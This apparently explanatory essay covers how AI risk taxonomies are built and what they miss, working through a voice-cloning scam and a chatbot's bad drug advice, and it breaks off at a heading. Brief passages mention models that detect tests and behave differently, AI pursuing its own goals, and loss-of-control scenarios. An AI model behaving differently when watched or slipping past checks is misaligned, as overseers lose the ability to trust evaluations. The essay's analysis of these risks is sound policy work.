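# Mapping AI risks for international cooperation: how risk taxonomies are built and what they miss

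## What is an AI risk taxonomy, and what do governments need it for?

An AI risk taxonomy classifies the ways artificial intelligence can cause harm, using defined categories and stated rules. Taxonomies vary in length. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, uses three headings: malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks, which arise as the technology spreads across society and the economy. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) compares several taxonomies, including one with thirteen categories for systemic risks alone, from democracy to warfare.

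Governments use these lists to decide what to monitor, what to regulate and what to raise with other governments. They need them partly for administrative reasons, because AI is used in banking, medicine, policing and defence, and officials in each field see different problems and have their own names for them. Shared names matter even more between countries. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that drafts common policy standards, spent over 18 months working with experts and officials to define "AI incident" and a few related terms. It did so because, according to the OECD's *Name it to tame it*, regulators in different jurisdictions need the same reference points to work on these problems together.

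### The basic terms, in one phone call

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2023), a consumer-protection agency, warned the public about scammers who use voice-cloning programs to impersonate relatives. In its example, a panicked voice that sounds exactly like the listener's grandson says he has wrecked a car, is in jail and needs money. The scammer has cloned the voice from a short recording, perhaps from a video the grandson posted online. *Examples of Family Emergency Scams*, a companion FTC page, adds that such callers press the victim to act quickly and often to keep the call secret, so that the victim does not check the story with the family. The alert does not describe a particular case, so the sums of money below are invented.

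A *hazard* is a source of possible harm, such as a capability, a defect or a practice. Even before the scammer calls, the program's ability to copy a voice from a few seconds of audio is a hazard. A vendor's practice of letting anyone upload another person's voice would be another.

*Harm* is damage that has occurred to people, property, institutions or the environment. If the grandmother wires $8,000, she loses the money and has also had a bad fright. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), which came out of the OECD's deliberations, classifies financial loss as harm to property and psychological harm as harm to health, so a single call can produce entries under two headings.

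*Risk* is the chance of a harm combined with its severity, in the simplest version by multiplying the two. If one in 200 scam calls with a cloned voice succeeds, and the average loss from a successful call is $8,000, the expected loss is $40 per call. If a better clone raises the success rate to one in 50, the expected loss rises to $160, even though the average loss from a successful call is unchanged. Nobody has good values for the real quantities. The closest measurement Bengio and colleagues cite comes from a study in which listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. That figure is the chance that the voice is convincing, not the chance that somebody pays, since a grandmother who is sure she is hearing her grandson may still call his mother to check.

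An *incident* is an event in which an AI system caused harm, such as the particular call that led this woman to pay. If she had nearly paid but then hung up, the call would have been a *near miss*. Reader comments under the FTC's alert describe many calls in which the scam failed. One woman received two calls in a voice just like her grandson's, told the caller to ask his parents for help, and hung up. She had no way of knowing whether AI produced the voice. Another reader described a similar scam from about five years earlier, when a human mimic seems more likely. So whether an event counts as an AI incident can depend on a fact that the victim rarely knows.

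The term "hazard" is used in different ways. Perset and Aranda define an AI hazard as an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident, and they count near misses as hazards. Near misses are worth distinguishing from sources of danger, because an engineer can remove a source, while a near miss is over by the time anyone hears of it and is useful because it helps identify the source.

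The last term is *taxonomy*. A domain taxonomy sorts risks by the kind of hazard or harm. Bengio and colleagues use one, and they put the call under malicious use, in a category for AI-generated content and criminal activity that groups scams with blackmail, defamation and bullying. A causal taxonomy sorts risks by what caused the harm, whether it was intended and when it happened. It would classify the same call as caused by a human, intentionally, after the system's release. The MIT AI Risk Repository, which Irigoyen and colleagues describe as a synthesis of earlier classifications, offers both kinds. A government can use the domain to help decide which ministry should take the matter on, and the cause to help decide where to intervene. Intentional misuse after release calls for different measures from a defect that the developer could have caught in testing.

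### Databases, registers and rankings

People often use "taxonomy" loosely for any list of AI dangers. Three other kinds of document look similar and do different jobs.

| Document | What it contains | Possible entry for the cloned voice |
|---|---|---|
| Taxonomy | Categories and the rules for sorting into them | "Fraud by impersonation", with a definition |
| Incident database | Reports of particular events | One call, with its date, place and loss |
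| Risk register | Risks with their priority, an owner and a plan for each | "Voice fraud: high priority; owner, head of payments; call back before any transfer" |
| Ranking | Risks in order of importance | Voice fraud above or below, say, AI-written malware |

An incident database is only as complete as the reporting behind it. The OECD compiles one from public sources. Bengio and colleagues show that the monthly number of events in it involving AI-generated content has risen significantly since 2021, but they find that systematic data on the frequency and severity of crimes using such content are still lacking. Individuals and institutions are often too embarrassed to report that a fake voice deceived them, or fear that reporting will bring further harm. A rising count may therefore reflect more fraud, more willingness to report it, or more press coverage. A taxonomy does not depend on reports,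 so it can include harms that have never happened, such as an epidemic started with an AI system's help. For the same reason, a category's inclusion is not evidence that the harm is common or even likely.

Rankings are the easiest to confuse with taxonomies, since a ranking can also consist of labelled categories. The European Union's AI Act ranks uses of AI in four categories, with stricter obligations for more serious risks: unacceptable risk, high risk, limited risk, and minimal or no risk. Irigoyen and colleagues give deepfakes (synthetic audio or video of real people) as an example of limited risk, where the main duty is to tell people that they are dealing with AI. That duty is sensible for an advertising agency but does little against a caller who relies on hiding the deception. Choosing a remedy therefore requires knowing the cause of a risk as well as its level.

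### Four steps from evidence to cooperation

Bengio and colleagues describe standard risk management as a cycle of identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, mitigating them, and governing the whole process. This cycle suits an organisation that can repair its own systems. A government preparing to negotiate with other governments has a different goal, and its work has four steps: identify the risks, classify them, rank them, and choose the ones that states should handle together. A risk can be dropped at any step, and the consequences depend on which step.

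A risk that nobody has identified gets no category, test or budget line, and people can easily mistake its absence from the list for safety. Bengio and colleagues warn against this inference in red-teaming, where testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Finding no risk does not show that the risk is low, because testers with little access or time often miss flaws. If the people assessing early voice software had asked only whether the speech sounded natural, a perfect score would have been a reason for concern, because realistic speech can be used to impersonate people.

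Risks lost in classification are harder to notice, because they are still written down. If officials file cloned-voice calls under "telephone fraud", the police will handle them like any other telephone fraud, and the record will no longer show the connection to a particular piece of software. If they spread the calls over fraud, identity theft and harassment, the number in each category looks small. The same label can also mean different things. Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risks" for what follows from widespread use of AI, and they point out that the EU's AI Act applies the same term to large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. Two delegations could agree to cooperate on systemic risks while each has different risks in mind.

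A risk that is ranked too low stays on the list but gets no staff. This usually happens because data on the risk is thin. Voice fraud, for example, looks rarer than it is because it is underreported, and losses of a few thousand dollars each look minor beside a power cut. Perset and Aranda allow for this by defining a serious incident as either a single event or a series of events, since many small incidents may add up to a grave one, but someone still has to add them up.

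In the final step, choosing, states can coordinate too little or too much. Suppose the scammer is in one country, the software company in another and the grandmother in a third. If each state leaves the matter to the others, police in the grandmother's country can do little more than warn pensioners. Bengio and colleagues list other problems caused by poor coordination, including firms relocating to avoid stricter rules and incompatible national standards. They also list drawbacks of coordination, which constrains sovereignty, leaves countries less room to experiment with different rules, and can require long talks between governments with divergent priorities. A risk's seriousness is therefore not enough to justify a treaty if one state can manage the risk alone.

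Failing to identify a risk is worse than rejecting it in negotiations, because a rejected risk leaves a written record that someone can use to reopen the question.

### Who can see what

All four steps require information, and the people who need it most usually don't have it. It helps to distinguish five positions.

Developers have the closest view of a model. They know what data they trained it on, what safety problems came up during development and how it did in internal tests, but Bengio and colleagues note that much of this remains undisclosed. Leading companies also have internal systems more capable than anything they offer the public. But developers cannot always predict what a new model will do, and they have trouble tracking its use across every sector where customers deploy it. If they release the model's weights (the numerical parameters that make the model work) for download,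 people can run the model where the developers cannot monitor it at all.

An outside evaluator sees only what the developer lets it see. It can ask the system questions the company did not think of, and Bengio and colleagues credit outside red teams with distinct insights. But their access is often limited, and models increasingly detect when they are being tested and behave differently. The developer's own testers face that second problem too.

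A regulator with legal powers can demand documents instead of asking for them. The EU's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 require companies to share some information about risks in some cases. Such powers apply only within the regulator's jurisdiction and only to records that exist, so a regulator can't use them to get results for tests that nobody ran.

When a foreign company's AI system causes harm in a country, that country's government often has no legal authority over the company. It can read what the company publishes, collect complaints from its own citizens, ask the company's home regulator for help or, if its market is large enough, require the company to provide information before entering it. Most governments are usually in this position. Bengio and colleagues reproduce a count in which about 65% of the notable AI models of 2024 came from the United States and 24% from China.

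The public has the documents that companies choose to release, press reports, incident databases and its own experience. That experience is evidence, but it is usually incomplete. The grandmother knows what she lost and what the voice sounded like, and her bank knows where the money went. If the scammer used an online service, the company that runs it may have the scammer's account and the uploaded recording. A regulator could perhaps combine this information if it knew which company to ask.

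### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers therefore often have to make decisions before they have clear evidence of the risks. Bengio and colleagues call this the *evidence dilemma*: AI systems change quickly but evidence about their risks emerges slowly, so acting early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, while waiting for proof may leave society exposed. The *Preliminary Report* of the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI likewise warns that governments that wait for clear evidence may miss their chance to act. At the report's launch in July 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait", as UN News (2026) reported. He argued that as the technology advances without common rules, states and their citizens lose the ability to shape where it ends up.

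Caution is reasonable because a rule that seems well founded when it is written can become outdated within a couple of years, and an international agreement is slower to amend than a national law. For example, several current rules use thresholds for training computing power to decide which models need stricter treatment. Developers have since found ways to improve a model by using more computing power when it answers, and Bengio and colleagues warn that this may weaken the thresholds.

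Voice cloning suggests that the dilemma is milder for some measures than for others. The FTC issued its warning in 2023 without figures on how common the calls were, and three years later Bengio and colleagues still found no systematic data. An agency that had insisted on a reliable count would still be waiting, while an early warning risked only some needless worry. A ban on voice-cloning software would have risked more, because the tools also have legitimate uses and a mistaken ban is hard to undo. How much proof a government should want depends on how much harm it would do by acting mistakenly or by mistakenly failing to act.

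One option is to decide in advance what evidence would trigger what response. Bengio and colleagues describe "if-then commitments", in which a developer promises to add specified safeguards once a model reaches a specified capability. In 2025 several developers went further, releasing new models with extra protections only because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. States could write agreements in the same form. But in most such schemes the developer runs the tests and announces the result, so a foreign government would have to rely on a company it cannot inspect to report that the condition had been met.

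Policymakers lack two kinds of evidence. Some does not exist yet, because nobody has run the study or the effects have not had time to appear, and waiting may help with that. The rest is already in developers' files, and governments will get it only if someone compels or persuades the developers to share it.

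## How is a taxonomy compiled from risks already described?

A government that cannot compel developers to open their files, and cannot wait for new research, can start with the risks others have already described. Companies, universities and ministries have published dozens of lists, with little coordination. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) set out to merge them in *The AI Risk Repository*. Their repository, based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has a database of risks copied from existing lists and two taxonomies for sorting them. It is a good case to study because the team published how it developed the taxonomies, including categories it tried and dropped.

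### Finding the lists

The team registered its search plan in advance, which lets readers check for later changes, and it reports adding two exclusion rules. In April 2024 it searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, and seven preprint servers, which host papers released before peer review. A document had to be in English, and its title, abstract or keywords had to contain a term for AI, a term such as "framework" or "taxonomy", and "risk", "harm" or "hazard". The search and suggestions from experts produced 17,288 records.

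Two people did the first sorting, using a program that ranks unread records by likely relevance and updates the ranking after each decision. They looked at 7,945 records and left the other 9,343 unread because they had gone through long runs of records without finding anything useful. To check the search, they had named in advance four papers that any good search should find. The program ranked one of them several thousand places down the queue, which the team attributes to a bug. A different model ranked it within the first two records. This is reassuring, but the check only works for papers the team already knew about.

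To be included, a document had to propose its own structured classification of risks that arise in many places and industries. The team excluded documents about a single industry, country, product or kind of risk, and documents that merely restated another classification. These rules keep the database general, but they would exclude a hospital regulator's classification of errors by diagnostic software, even if it covered medicine more precisely than any document the team included.

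The team read 91 documents in full, and 43 qualified. The database search found 21 of these, following references and citations turned up another 13, and experts, including people who had written documents already on the list, suggested the other 9. A keyword search alone would have missed more than half, and a ministry that relies on one to compile its own list can expect to miss a similar share.

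The team is still collecting risks. It asks each newly included document's authors what the collection is missing, takes suggestions through a public form, and reviews them about every three months. Between May 2024 and March 2025 it received 44 suggestions and accepted 22. The first version held 777 risks from 43 documents. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed version, reports 1,725 risks from 74 documents. The nine newest sources, listed in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), include a British government paper, a framework from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, and two taxonomies based on reports of real incidents, one using 499 and the other 135.

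### Copying out the risks

Five members of the team copied every category and subcategory into a spreadsheet, with its description and page number. They kept the original wording and tried not to interpret it, following grounded theory, an approach in social research that derives categories from the data instead of from the researcher's expectations. Anyone can therefore check an entry against its source, but imprecise wording is also carried over. Slattery and colleagues give the example of a source that says "the model generates" biased text. The coder records the AI system as the cause, even where the writers probably blamed the developers.

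The preprint's 2025 revision, on which the percentages below are based, covers 65 documents, only eight of which define "risk". The team defined it broadly, as the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence associated with developing or deploying AI, so an entry in the database needs no estimate of probability or severity. Under a stricter definition, many entries would be hazards or types of harm rather than risks.

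### Fitting the risks into a scheme

Best-fit framework synthesis is a compromise between inventing categories from scratch, which is slow for hundreds of quotations, and forcing the quotations into a ready-made scheme, which distorts them. Researchers choose the published scheme that best suits their purpose and sort the quotations into it. They then look for common themes among those that do not fit, change the scheme to accommodate them, and sort again. They stop when nearly every quotation fits.

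For the domain taxonomy, the MIT team started from *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (2022) by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, a revision of their widely cited 2021 paper. The 2022 taxonomy had six areas, divided into twenty subcategories, and marked each risk as observed or anticipated. One member of the MIT team tried to sort 100 risks into it. The risks that most often did not fit were about AI systems that fail or that attackers can break into, probably because the taxonomy was written for language models rather than AI in general. The team added a seventh domain for safety and failures, and new subdomains, including governance failure and competition between developers. After sorting another 100 risks, it reworded labels that only made sense for text. It then sorted the remaining 577 and split one crowded subdomain into two, one for AI systems that pursue their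 own goals and one for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. The team later added a subdomain for risks that arise when AI systems interact with one another, for a total of 24.

| Domain | Subdomains |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; exposure to toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; security vulnerabilities and attacks |
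| Misinformation | False or misleading information; pollution of the information ecosystem |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm |
| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | Concentration of power; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm |
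| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks |

The MIT team's taxonomy lost two useful distinctions that Weidinger and colleagues had made. It folded their separate subcategory for material harm from false or poor information, with medicine and law as the examples, into false information in general. It also dropped their distinction between observed and anticipated risks, though a government would like to know which of the listed harms have already happened. Weidinger and colleagues classed fraud as only anticipated in 2022, and the FTC issued its warning about cloned voices the next year.

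The causal taxonomy began as a grid in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous Artificial Intelligence* (2016) by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. The grid classifies AI systems by when they become dangerous (before or after deployment) and how (on purpose, by mistake, through their environment, or independently), which gives eight pathways. For example, using a language model to write fake news for political gain falls under "after deployment, on purpose".

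Problems appeared as soon as several people used the grid. They disagreed about how much "cause" covered, because intent and timing also seemed to be part of a cause. They chose "environment" whenever nobody in particular was responsible, so it was a poor label for an intention. They also had to use "ambiguous" for risks that were clear but came from neither humans nor AI (one source mentioned aliens). The team replaced "cause" with "actor", then changed it to "entity" after an expert objected that a tool is not an actor. It also reduced each factor to two main options and "other".

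| Factor | Options | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human, AI, other | Whose decision or action causes the risk |
| Intent | Intentional, unintentional, other | Whether the outcome is an expected result of pursuing a goal |
| Timing | Before deployment, after deployment, other | When the risk occurs |

Yampolskiy had not defined deployment, so to classify risks by timing, the MIT team took it to begin when end users, and not only developers, are using the product. Under that definition, risks from internal deployment, where a developer uses an AI system inside the company, would usually count as "before deployment", however much the company relies on the system. Officials who filter the database for deployed systems could overlook those risks.

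### Why one taxonomy was not enough

The team had hoped for a single scheme, but the sources classified risks in different ways. Some classified how danger arises, with categories such as "humans create dangerous AI by mistake". Others listed particular hazards and harms, such as noisy training data or misuse. A developer's mistake can lead to almost any harm, and almost any harm can have several causes, so neither kind of category fits inside the other. But the two work well together as separate labels on the same risk.

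In the subdomain of unfair discrimination, for example, Slattery and colleagues found that 80% of entries present the risk as unintentional and 3% as intentional. A legislator who reads only the domain label might write a law against deliberate bias, when most entries describe something closer to negligence, such as incomplete data or a design that nobody checked on the people it would affect. A duty to test would then do more than a penalty for malice. Classifying entries by both domain and intent also shows where the sources disagree. For the concentration of power, 38% of entries present it as intentional, 28% as unintentional, and the rest are unclear or mixed.

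### Two cases, sorted by hand

The cloned-voice call (human, intentional, after deployment) fits the scheme well. It belongs to the subdomain of fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, which by definition includes impersonating a trusted person for money. In the sources, 79% of the entries in this subdomain also give humans as the cause, and 81% describe the harm as intentional.

The scam could still be coded under *disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale*, because Slattery and colleagues' longer description of that subdomain mentions phishing messages that include the cloned voice of a loved one. A coder could settle the matter by purpose, since that subdomain is mainly about swaying politics, opinion and behaviour, and the caller only wants the grandmother's money. But the coder would have to work out that rule alone. The subdomain numbering also differs between versions. On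 the repository's website, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* numbers fraud as 4.2 and cyberattacks and weapons as 4.3, while the preprint has them the other way round. Two delegations that agree to prioritise "subdomain 4.2" could therefore mean different risks, one fraud and the other cyberattacks and weapons.

The second case is much harder to classify because it could fall under at least four subdomains. Suppose a man who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a chatbot whether he can add ibuprofen for a sore knee. The chatbot wrongly tells him that the combination is safe. Taking both drugs raises the risk of serious bleeding, and a week later he is in hospital.

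| Subdomain | Why the case fits | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| False or misleading information | The answer was wrong, and nobody intended that | Give the model better medical sources |
| Exposure to toxic content | The description includes misleading high-risk advice | Block answers on drug combinations |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | He trusted a chatbot where he needed a pharmacist | Warn users and refer them to a professional |
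| Lack of capability or robustness | The system was unreliable in a critical use | Require testing before release |

If the chatbot answers the same question correctly in English and wrongly in his own language, unequal performance across groups becomes a fifth.

Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that their domains overlap, and they told coders to choose the single most relevant one. Following that instruction puts the entry in one place but doesn't explain why it belongs there. The choice matters in this case because each subdomain suggests a different remedy, and probably a different office in the ministry to handle it.

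The subdomains overlap because they name different steps in the sequence that led to the man's injury. An unreliable system produced a false answer, he relied on it, and he bled. Lack of robustness is a defect, false information is an output, and overreliance is something a user does. The bleeding has no subdomain because the scheme has no general category for physical injury. Slattery and colleagues describe the domain taxonomy in the 2026 abstract as a classification by effects, but much of it classifies causes. The OECD's definitions start from harm to health, property and so on, so the injury would have been classified first under them and the defect later. Irigoyen and colleagues describe another way of dividing risks, the AI Risk Atlas, whose main categories are a system's inputs, its inference, its outputs and non-technical matters.

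The causal taxonomy's options exclude one another, so each risk gets one entity, one intent and one time. This works only because mixed or unclear cases go under "other", which holds 20% of the entries for entity, 25% for timing and 31% for intent. The man's case is hard to classify because the entity could be the AI system that wrote the answer, the developer who released it or the patient who believed it. The choice may depend on the subdomain. AI is listed as the cause in 90% of the entries under false information but only 22% of those under overreliance, where humans are listed in 45%. Intent is also hard to assign. A developer that releases a chatbot knowing it gets some drug questions wrong can expect such errors. Read literally, the definition counts an expected outcome of pursuing a goal as intentional, though hardly anyone would say the company meant to hurt him.

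### Would two coders agree?

The preprint does not measure how consistently risks were coded. One person extracted each risk and another coded it, and the coder discussed it with the team when they thought it relevant. The team did compare decisions about which documents to include, and in a trial two reviewers agreed on 21 of 23. But deciding whether a paper contains a taxonomy is much easier than coding a risk, which can mean deciding whether bad drug advice is misinformation.

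A test would be cheap. Two officials could sort the same 100 descriptions without consulting each other. Suppose they choose the same subdomain for 70 of them. Some of those matches would be luck, so statisticians usually correct for chance with a measure called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose the officials agree on 70 of 100 descriptions and would have matched on 8 by chance. Then κ is (0.70 − 0.08) / (1 − 0.08), or about 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A single average would also hide the most important differences, because coders might agree almost every time on scams and hardly ever on medical advice. Officials should calculate agreement for each subdomain before anyone compares totals between countries.

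Where coders often disagree, the easiest fix is to allow more than one label. Someone searching the database for medical harm can still find an entry if it appears under three subdomains. Coders need to choose a single label only when the officials want totals, and the officials then need a written rule, whichever one they prefer. For example, coders could file each case under the earliest link in the chain that somebody could have fixed, which would always put the man's case under lack of robustness.

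### Starting from rules, or from the people harmed

Researchers can also compile a taxonomy from documents that were never meant as lists of risks, as Zeng and colleagues did when they built AIR 2024 from company policies and laws. This helps negotiators because every category corresponds to something a company or government has already put in writing, so two states can compare their existing rules before drafting new ones. But people write rules about conduct they have already thought to restrict. A usage policy tells customers what they may not do with a product, and a company has little reason to use it to list the product's own failures. When the MIT team coded AIR 2024's categories, it found entries for all three kinds of malicious use but none for false information or for any of the system failures. The taxonomy therefore covers the scammer well, but the case of the man with the sore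 knee would have to go under overreliance, which treats the mistake as the user's.

Shelby and colleagues, in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2023), start with the people harmed, as do Abercrombie and colleagues (2024), so they include harms that an engineer might not count. Slattery and colleagues rely on Shelby and colleagues for much of what they write about systems that work badly for some groups. This material covers the extra effort those users must make, their frustration, and their feeling that the product was built for somebody else, none of which an accuracy score measures.

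However, people who have suffered a harm often cannot see what caused it. The man in hospital can describe the advice and the bleeding, but he knows nothing about the training data or the tests that nobody ran. Consistent with this, the MIT team put no entries from either taxonomy under system safety and failures. Abercrombie and colleagues do have entries under cyberattacks and weapons, though Shelby and colleagues have none, so a focus on victims does not by itself rule out large-scale dangers. A complaints office would be better off with categories like those in the two taxonomies, which match what a complainant can report, and investigators could add the cause.

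### Counting mentions

A team that merges existing lists cannot include a risk that none of them contains, however carefully it works. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that this limit applies to their own sources, most of which neither review the literature systematically nor explain how they arrived at their categories. Documents that specify a kind of AI most commonly choose language models, so the database's coverage of other systems depends on someone else describing their risks first. For example, a framework by Perlo and colleagues on robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world entered the database in December 2025. If nobody had published it in a suitable form, the database would have had no entries from it, even if the risks were just as real.

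A risk's share of the database is a poor measure of how much concern it attracts, because the share also depends on how finely documents divide that risk. Exposure to toxic content makes up 8% of the risks and unfair discrimination 6%, but 63% of the documents mention discrimination and only 33% mention toxic content. The documents that cover toxic content evidently divide it into more categories. The total number of risks also depends on how finely each framework divides them. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, nine frameworks added about 600 categories in April 2025 and another nine added about 200 that December, but this drop doesn't show that AI was creating fewer new dangers.

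Repetition also inflates the counts. Weidinger and colleagues wrote three of the 65 documents in the MIT database, and the risks in them are nearly identical. The database also draws on the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, so a government that finds the same risk in both does not have two independent sources for it.

An expert who reviewed the causal taxonomy suggested recording severity and probability, since policymakers would want them. The team agreed but left this for later, so ranking the 24 subdomains requires a separate exercise, such as an expert survey. Fraud and scams account for 5% of the entries and false information for 3%, but a health ministry can't tell from these figures whether cloned voices or bad drug advice will hurt more people.

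## How can risks be identified before they have caused harm?

To find risks that nobody has listed yet, a ministry has to examine a system and work out how it could hurt someone, as safety engineers do in aviation and nuclear power. Five methods are common, and all of them work better with information that usually only the developer has.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What only the developer usually has |
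|---|---|---|---|
| Failure mode and effects analysis | A description of the design | A ranked list of failures, with causes and effects | The full design; failure rates from tests and logs |
| System-theoretic process analysis | A map of who controls what, and the losses to avoid | Commands that could cause harm, and when | Who can halt a release; how long warnings take to reach them |
| Scenario work | Trends, capabilities, people's motives, existing protections | Chains of events and places to interrupt them | Test results for unreleased systems; release plans |
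| Horizon scanning | Research papers, patents, product news, experts' tips | A watch list of developments | What its in-house systems can already do |
| Fault tree | One harm, and the events that could lead to it | The combinations of events that would cause it, sometimes with a probability | How often its safeguards fail |

### Examining the parts

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts list the ways each component of a system can fail, then work out the causes and effects of each failure. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) traces the method to a US military procedure of 1949. Analysts usually score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores to get a risk priority number.

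Suppose the chatbot that told a man on warfarin he could safely add ibuprofen had a filter to send drug questions to a vetted medical source, but the filter missed questions that used a brand name. The developer might score this fault 9 for severity, 3 for frequency and 8 for difficulty of detection, since a wrong answer can read as well as a right one. Multiplying these gives 216. An hour's outage might score 3, 4 and 1, which gives 12, so the developer would fix the filter first. But a trivial fault with scores of 3, 9 and 8 would also get 216, and nobody would think it as urgent as a rare fault that can kill.

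The scores can also be largely a matter of opinion. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) ties them to numbers, with frequency ranging from below 0.01% to above 5%, but acknowledges that they remain subjective because reliable data is often missing. A developer can at least consult its logs for some of this data.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) extends the list of things that can fail beyond the model to its data, the outside tools it uses, and the people around it. For example, a supplier might change an interface without notice, or staff might not know whom to alert. But an analyst who checks each part separately can miss harms that arise when every part works as intended.

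### Examining who controls what

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed by the safety engineers Nancy Leveson and John Thomas, is designed to find those harms. Analysts draw a diagram showing who or what gives commands and what feedback each receives. For each command, they ask what would happen if it never came, came when it shouldn't, came at the wrong time, or lasted too long or not long enough.

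In the chatbot company, for example, a safety team can withdraw a faulty version, but it learns of faults from customer service, which sorts complaints once a week. Although customer service meets its weekly target and the safety team acts the day it hears, patients still get dangerous advice for up to a week after the first complaint. A faster route for medical complaints would fix this, but an analyst studying only the filter would probably not suggest it.

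*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives a more alarming example. An automated checker approves a disguised request for a laboratory protocol while the human override is delayed, and a malicious user gets instructions for making a pathogen. An outsider could guess that such a checker exists, but not how long the override takes.

STPA requires agreement on which losses to prevent. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) points out that engineers have traditionally used it where people agree on what is unsafe, such as an aeroplane that could crash. A chatbot that refuses every drug question avoids giving bad advice but leaves a worried patient without help. Someone has to decide whether that counts as a loss before the analysis can start.

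### Scenarios and early signs

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) need at least a system design to examine, but scenario work can start earlier. According to Touzet and colleagues, a complete scenario includes the initial hazard, the conditions it needs, the events that follow in causal order, the barriers that might stop them and the final harm.

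*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes building scenarios by extrapolating trends for the near future and by inventing credible situations for the distant future. It also describes workshop techniques in which a facilitator applies words such as "no", "more" and "less" to each part of a process. With voice cloning, these words might prompt someone to ask what happens if a program needs less recorded speech to copy a voice, or if banks allow no time to cancel a payment.

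Horizon scanning is the regular search for early signs of change. Someone concerned about fraud could have tracked how much recorded speech a voice-cloning program needs. Once that fell to a few seconds, they would have had a reason to write a scenario about fake calls from family members, but no evidence yet that scammers would make them. Scanning is weakest where developers use their most capable systems only in-house, because there may be no public sign to find.

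### Chains of events for catastrophes

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, applies this kind of reasoning to six large risks. Chin first describes each along seven dimensions. Two of them, intent and entity, are also in the MIT team's causal taxonomy. The other five are:

- *competency*: whether the AI does harm by succeeding or by failing
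- *polarity*: whether one AI system is involved or several interact
- *linearity*: whether events follow in a simple sequence or feed back on one another
- *reach*: whether the harm stays with those involved or spills over to others
- *order*: whether the harm is a direct effect or a consequence of an earlier one

Chin then breaks each risk into a hazard, an event and a consequence.

| Risk | Hazard | Event | Consequence |
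|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | A model with relevant capabilities | Release of a harmful agent | Mass injury and death |
| Cyber offence | A model that can attack computer systems | A cyberattack | Damage to infrastructure, supply chains or peace |
| Sudden loss of control | A superintelligent AI | The AI makes bioweapons and drones | Human extinction |
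| Gradual loss of control | AI with general capabilities | AI displaces human labour | Humans lose autonomy |
| Environmental risk | Energy-intensive data centres | More use of carbon-intensive energy | Environmental harm |
| Geopolitical risk | Unstable relations between states | Almost any trigger | War |

The dimensions help identify general measures, such as checking customers' identities where the harm is intentional, and the chains help identify where to intervene. In the biological case, a government can restrict the AI tool that helps design the agent, or it can prepare for a pandemic. A country without AI companies can prepare for a pandemic on its own. For gradual loss of control, Chin places most measures late in the chain, because few people want to prevent AI from being useful.

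Some of the labels are doubtful. Chin classes the reach of biological weapons as "internalized", meaning that the harm falls mainly on those involved in the activity, although a pandemic would mostly kill people who were not involved. A government that used this column to pick risks for international talks would leave out one of the strongest candidates. Chin also labels the competency of gradual loss of control "variable" in the discussion but "competent" in the summary. Chin acknowledges that the dimensions are subjective.

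Chin chose the six risks because people already discuss them, so choosing them could not reveal new risks. The dimensions may be more useful for finding gaps. None of the six risks arises mainly because an AI system performs its task badly, so an analyst could ask what a catastrophe of that kind would look like. One possibility is a widely used medical model that makes the same dosing error in thousands of hospitals.

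Chin's chain for sudden loss of control, taken from a fictional scenario, goes from weapons and drones to extinction in a single step. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, divide that step into an illustrative sequence in which harmful effects spread widely, attempts to intervene fail, a catastrophe engulfs civilisation, and survival or recovery fails. They want separate evidence for each link. People live in scattered places and adapt, so showing that AI could cause a global disaster does not show that everyone would die.

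This October 2026 article also distinguishes extinction from two other end states. In an irreversible collapse, people may survive but can never restore a viable civilisation. In permanent disempowerment, people may even prosper, but they can never regain their influence over the future. Disempowerment need not begin with a disaster, so a government watching for it would check whether people can still take back decisions they have handed to machines.

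Sienicki and Sienicki call their work a failure-mode analysis, but they do not carry out a standard failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), and they give no scores or probabilities. Their "capability-control gap" subtracts society's capacity to control AI from what AI can do, but they accept that neither quantity has an agreed unit. Governments therefore cannot use the article to estimate how likely extinction is. Negotiators can use it to avoid treating evidence for one link in the chain leading to extinction, such as a model that helps design pathogens, as evidence for the whole chain. Evidence for one link may still be enough to justify controls on that link.

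### A fault tree with invented numbers

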